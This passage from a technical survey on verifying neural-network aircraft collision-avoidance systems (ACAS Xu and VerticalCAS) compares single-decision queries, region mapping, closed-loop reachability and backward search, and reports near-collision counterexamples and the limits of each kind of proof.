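The "safe" share ranges from 0% to 63.5% on the same networks and properties. α,β-CROWN's results show that between 16.5% and 36.5% of the instances are violated. Leaving out the 40 unsettled instances would raise α,β-CROWN's "safe" share to 79% without proving any more instances safe.

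### What a verification report must state

Another person can judge a verdict only if the report includes:

- the exact network file, its number format, and all processing between the sensors and the network and between the network and the motors
- the query files, with X in physical units, the unsafe outputs, and the treatment of ties
- for claims over time, the dynamics, the limits on disturbances, the control period, and the horizon
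- the tool's version, settings, hardware and time limit, and whether its "safe" answers are proofs, with the confidence level if they are not
- the number of "safe", "violated" and "unknown" answers, with timeouts and crashes counted as "unknown"
- the smallest proven margin, the counterexamples with their replayed outputs, and any checkable proofs
- the share of logged decisions that fall inside X, and which policy and environment produced the log

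## One collision-avoidance system, five questions

Researchers have pursued all five goals with neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, so these networks show how much the choice of question matters. Several verifiers can now answer each standard query about a single decision of the ACAS Xu networks in under two minutes, but a closed-loop analysis showed that the same networks can steer aircraft into near-collisions.

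### ACAS Xu and VerticalCAS

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it advises the aircraft carrying it (the ownship) whether to turn to avoid another aircraft (the intruder). Its designers modelled encounters with known probabilities for what happens after each action. They used dynamic programming, which works backward from the possible outcomes, to score every action in every state, and stored the scores in a large table. According to Bak and Tran, a set of neural networks later compressed this table by a factor of 1,000.

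VerticalCAS advises on climbing and descending instead of turning, and its networks also imitate a table. The two systems use different networks:

| | ACAS Xu | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 45, for 5 previous advisories and 9 values of the time until vertical separation is lost | 9, one for each previous advisory |
| Inputs | distance, two angles, two speeds | relative altitude, climb rate, time until horizontal separation is lost |
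| ReLU units per network | 300, in 6 layers of 50 | 100, in 5 layers of 20 |
| Advisories | clear of conflict; weak or strong turn, left or right | clear of conflict; do not climb; do not descend; six that order a climb or descent |
| Chosen advisory | lowest score | highest score |

"Clear of conflict" means that the ownship doesn't need to manoeuvre.

These networks stand in for policies trained by reinforcement learning and have the same form, mapping a state to a score for every action. But they learned from a table that covers the whole range of states, not by trial and error. A reinforcement learning agent sees mostly the states its own actions lead to, so its policy may behave less regularly in states it rarely visited. Good results on ACAS Xu therefore don't show that such a policy will be as easy to verify.

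### Three goals, one set of queries

Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks along with Reluplex in 2017. Property 3, the earlier example, requires a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Property 4 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying away, but more slowly than the ownship. The ownship is catching up, so "clear of conflict" is again the wrong advice.

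For these networks, proving local safety, finding failures and checking at scale all use the same queries. The 2025 competition ran 186 queries, checking properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. With a limit of 116 seconds per query, the whole set takes at most six hours, whereas in 2017 a single query could take days.

All seven tools described by Kaulen and colleagues attempted this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum settled all 186 queries. These three did equally well even though their main techniques (linear relaxation, clause learning and star sets) belong to different rows of the survey's selection advice. Each can prove a property or produce a counterexample, so the choice depends on practical matters. For instance, nnenum needs neither a GPU nor a commercial licence.

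This result may not carry over to other networks of the same size. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University proposed another benchmark for the same competition. Their program, Relusplitter, rewrites existing networks, including some from ACAS Xu, so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. It does this by turning units that were always active or always inactive into units that can be either. Two networks that give identical advice in every situation can therefore take very different amounts of time to verify.

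The properties also cover only a small part of the system's operating range. ACAS Xu operates at distances of up to 60,760 ft, but Property 3 applies only from 1,500 to 1,800 ft, about 0.5% of that range, and it restricts the angles and speeds as well.

### Mapping one advisory

Marzari and colleagues used VerticalCAS to compare region-mapping methods. For each network, they mapped the inputs for which the first of the nine outputs scores highest. If the outputs follow the order in the table above, the first is "clear of conflict", so the map shows where the system gives no instruction. As with the maps of the control tasks, these inputs aren't necessarily unsafe.

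The approximate methods had to reach 90% coverage. The averages over all the networks were:

| Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

For nine networks, exact enumeration would take about 16 hours, PREMAP about two minutes and RF-ProVe about three seconds. Marzari and colleagues describe RF-ProVe as 20 times faster than PREMAP, although the times in their table differ by a factor of 43. PREMAP is still the better choice for most purposes here. It returns equally few regions and proves every point in them correct, and two minutes is short enough for a check that a developer runs occasionally. The speed of the sampling methods matters more on larger problems or when the developer retrains the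 networks often.

Each of the three approximate maps leaves out almost a tenth of the region, so anyone checking whether VerticalCAS ever gives no alert in a dangerous state needs an exact map or an outer bound. They also need to define which states are dangerous, and this depends on how the aircraft move.

### Ten seconds of VerticalCAS

ARCH-COMP 2026 includes VerticalCAS as a closed-loop benchmark. Its networks have the same name and number of outputs as those in the mapping study, but their layers may differ in size, so the running times in the two studies should not be compared.

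In the benchmark, the intruder is 129 to 133 ft below the ownship, which is descending towards it at one of four speeds. The aircraft will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. The system issues an advisory every second, and the pilot responds with one of up to three accelerations. For "do not descend", for example, the pilot may accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is 32.2 ft/s². The vertical distance must stay above 100 ft at each of the next ten steps, whatever the pilot chooses.

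None of the tools checked all the pilot's choices. They fixed a rule instead, which was either to take the middle acceleration every time or to take the one that brings the ownship closest to the intruder. Sasaki and colleagues report the following results:

| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Acceleration closest to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | violated |
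| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight cases, and JuliaReach, which used only the middle acceleration, agrees with them on its four cases. Every check took less than 0.4 seconds. The tiny initial sets help. For instance, CROWN-Reach could show that only one advisory was possible at each step, so it never had to follow several at once.

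The property covers every possible choice by the pilot, so a violation under either rule is enough to refute it at 22.5 ft/s and above. The question is still open at 19.5 ft/s, because choosing the closest acceleration at every step isn't necessarily the worst plan over ten steps. Each choice also affects later advisories. Three choices per second give at most 3^10 = 59,049 sequences, and checking them all at 0.2 seconds each would take a little over three hours.

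Some of the violations are not caused by the networks. Suppose the ownship starts 129 ft above the intruder and descends at 25.5 ft/s. Even if the pilot immediately pulls up with the strongest permitted acceleration, g/3 or 10.7 ft/s², the ownship loses 20.1 ft in the first second and 9.4 ft in the next. The vertical distance is then 99.5 ft, so no advisory could have satisfied the property. At 22.5 ft/s, the result depends on the pilot's response. If the system orders a climb immediately, the smallest distance is 102.8 ft with the middle acceleration and 97.7 ft with the gentlest.

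The property also doesn't test for collisions. The benchmark defines a near mid-air collision as both a vertical distance below 100 ft and a horizontal distance below 500 ft, but the ten steps end 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A violation means that the aircraft were too close in altitude while still far apart horizontally, and a proof doesn't cover those last 15 seconds, which are the most dangerous. A test of whether VerticalCAS prevents collisions would have to continue until the aircraft meet.

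Anyone who rebuilds the benchmark should also check its units. The competition report gives the target climb rates as 1,500 and 2,500 ft/s, both faster than sound, so the designers presumably meant feet per minute. The difference matters because the pilot stops accelerating once the ownship reaches the target rate.

### From first contact to near-collision: ACAS Xu

Bak and Tran analysed the complete ACAS Xu system, including the switching between its 45 networks. They asked whether two aircraft that start outside the system's range can come within 500 ft of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed, all of which favour the system.

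They avoided reasoning about the networks' layers by rounding the state before each network receives it. At first, they rounded positions to 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft/s and the ownship's heading to 1.5°. All the states in one cell then lead to the same advisory, and running the network once is enough to find it. The analysis works backward from the near-collisions:

1. Divide all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 sets of states.
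2. For each set, compute exactly which states could have led to it one second earlier under a given advisory.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of these earlier states, and keep only those for which the system really gives that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left or until one lies outside the system's range. In the latter case, the rounded system has a path to a near-collision.

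Whenever they found such a path, Bak and Tran replayed it without rounding. If the original system avoided the near-collision, they used finer rounding and searched again. The search has no fixed horizon, so it covers encounters of any length as long as the backward search terminates, which it did in practice.

The first near-collisions usually appeared in less than a minute, and they also occurred in the original system. Four of them show different problems:

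| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing paths | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft still come within 309 ft of each other |
| Intruder from behind | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The system turns the ownship back into the intruder's path |
| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The system keeps ordering right turns in the last few seconds |
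| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | The advisory flips from a left turn to a right turn late in the encounter |

The case with the intruder behind is the most worrying because the system causes the near-collision. Given their initial positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 ft apart if the ownship had flown straight. Bak and Tran point out that developers often judge such systems by how many near-collisions they prevent overall. A system can do well on that measure and still cause some near-collisions itself. The case with the fast ownship is much less clear-cut because the final distance was 498.5 ft, just below the limit.

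With the slow intruder, the likely cause is how the system represents angles. The advisory flips when the intruder's relative angle jumps from −180° to 180°. These two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. An ordinary step-wise query can miss this problem because a small box around 180° contains only the states on one side of the jump. The user also has to check a second box near −180° and compare the advice in the two.

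Bak and Tran did not test the ten single-decision properties, but the competition applies those properties to the same 45 networks. Properties 3 and 4 would not have helped in the case with the intruder behind, whatever the verification results, because both concern an intruder straight ahead and this one was at least 76° off straight ahead at every decision. The system made a series of individually plausible turns that ended in a near-collision.

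### What the safety proof covers

Most of the early failures combined a slow ownship with a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast ownships only. They proved it for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s by checking 3.7 million sets in about 32 minutes. When they tried speeds from 950 to 1,000 ft/s, they found the failure at 964 ft/s.

The proof applies to the system with rounding. To rely on it, a developer has to put the same rounding into the aircraft's software, which may make the advice slightly worse. In return, the method works with networks of any size or type, because it only has to run them, though the number of inputs must still be small.

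Like other discrete-time methods, the proof covers the aircraft's positions only at each decision, here once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 ft/s each can cross the 1,000 ft wide danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, between two decisions. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time by enlarging the sets, but the published proof doesn't do this. The favourable assumptions make the failures more convincing, because the system fails even under ideal conditions, but they weaken the proof, because a real intruder may turn.

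Earlier work had proved a related system, HorizontalCAS, safe at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s in 227 CPU hours. Bak and Tran proved ACAS Xu with rounding safe at the same speeds in 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, which is up to about two CPU hours. The speedup is therefore closer to a factor of 100 than to the 13,000 obtained by comparing the two reported times directly. The HorizontalCAS networks also have half as many units per layer as the ACAS Xu networks, which should make them easier to analyse, but the method used to verify them can also account for sensor errors and pilot delay.

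### Would simulation have found the failures?

Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near-collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were losing vertical separation, about one encounter in 21 million led to a near-collision.

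The simulations could therefore show that ACAS Xu is unsafe, but they were misleading about when. In the simulated failures at equal altitude, the ownship flew at 133 ft/s on average and never faster than 452 ft/s. (One sentence of the paper describes a fast ownship and a slow intruder, but the figures show the opposite.) A decision-maker who saw only these results might have allowed the system on any aircraft that stays above 500 ft/s. But the backward search found a failure at equal altitude with an ownship speed of 882 ft/s, as well as the one at 964 ft/s.

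### The answers side by side

The times below come from different networks and machines, so they show what each question demands but don't rank the methods.

| Question | Method | Answer | Time | What a decision-maker may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does ACAS Xu follow a given rule near a given state? | Star-set reachability (nnenum) | All 186 queries settled | At most 116 s per query | Whether the rule holds in the states it covers, but not whether the aircraft stay apart |
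| Does any input break the rule? | Clause learning (NeuralSAT) | All 186 queries settled | At most 116 s per query | Which cases to repair, but not how often they occur |
| Do the rules hold across all 45 networks? | Linear relaxation (α,β-CROWN) | All 186 queries settled | At most 6 hours in total | Which networks break a rule, but nothing about states outside the ten properties |
| Where does VerticalCAS give one particular advisory? | Preimage bounds (PREMAP) | 15 regions, 90.8% coverage | 12.8 s per network | Where the system certainly gives this advisory, but not where it is unsafe |
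| Does VerticalCAS keep 100 ft of vertical distance for 10 seconds? | Closed-loop reachability | No at 22.5 ft/s and above; open at 19.5 ft/s | Less than 0.4 s per case | Nothing yet about collisions, because the check ends too early |
| Can ACAS Xu lead to a near-collision? | Backward search with rounding | Yes | Usually less than a minute | These networks should not be the only protection across the full range of speeds |
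| Can it do so with an ownship at 1,000 ft/s or faster? | Backward search with rounding | No, at the one-second checks | 32 minutes | The system is safe at those moments if the aircraft uses the same rounding, the intruder flies straight and the other assumptions hold |
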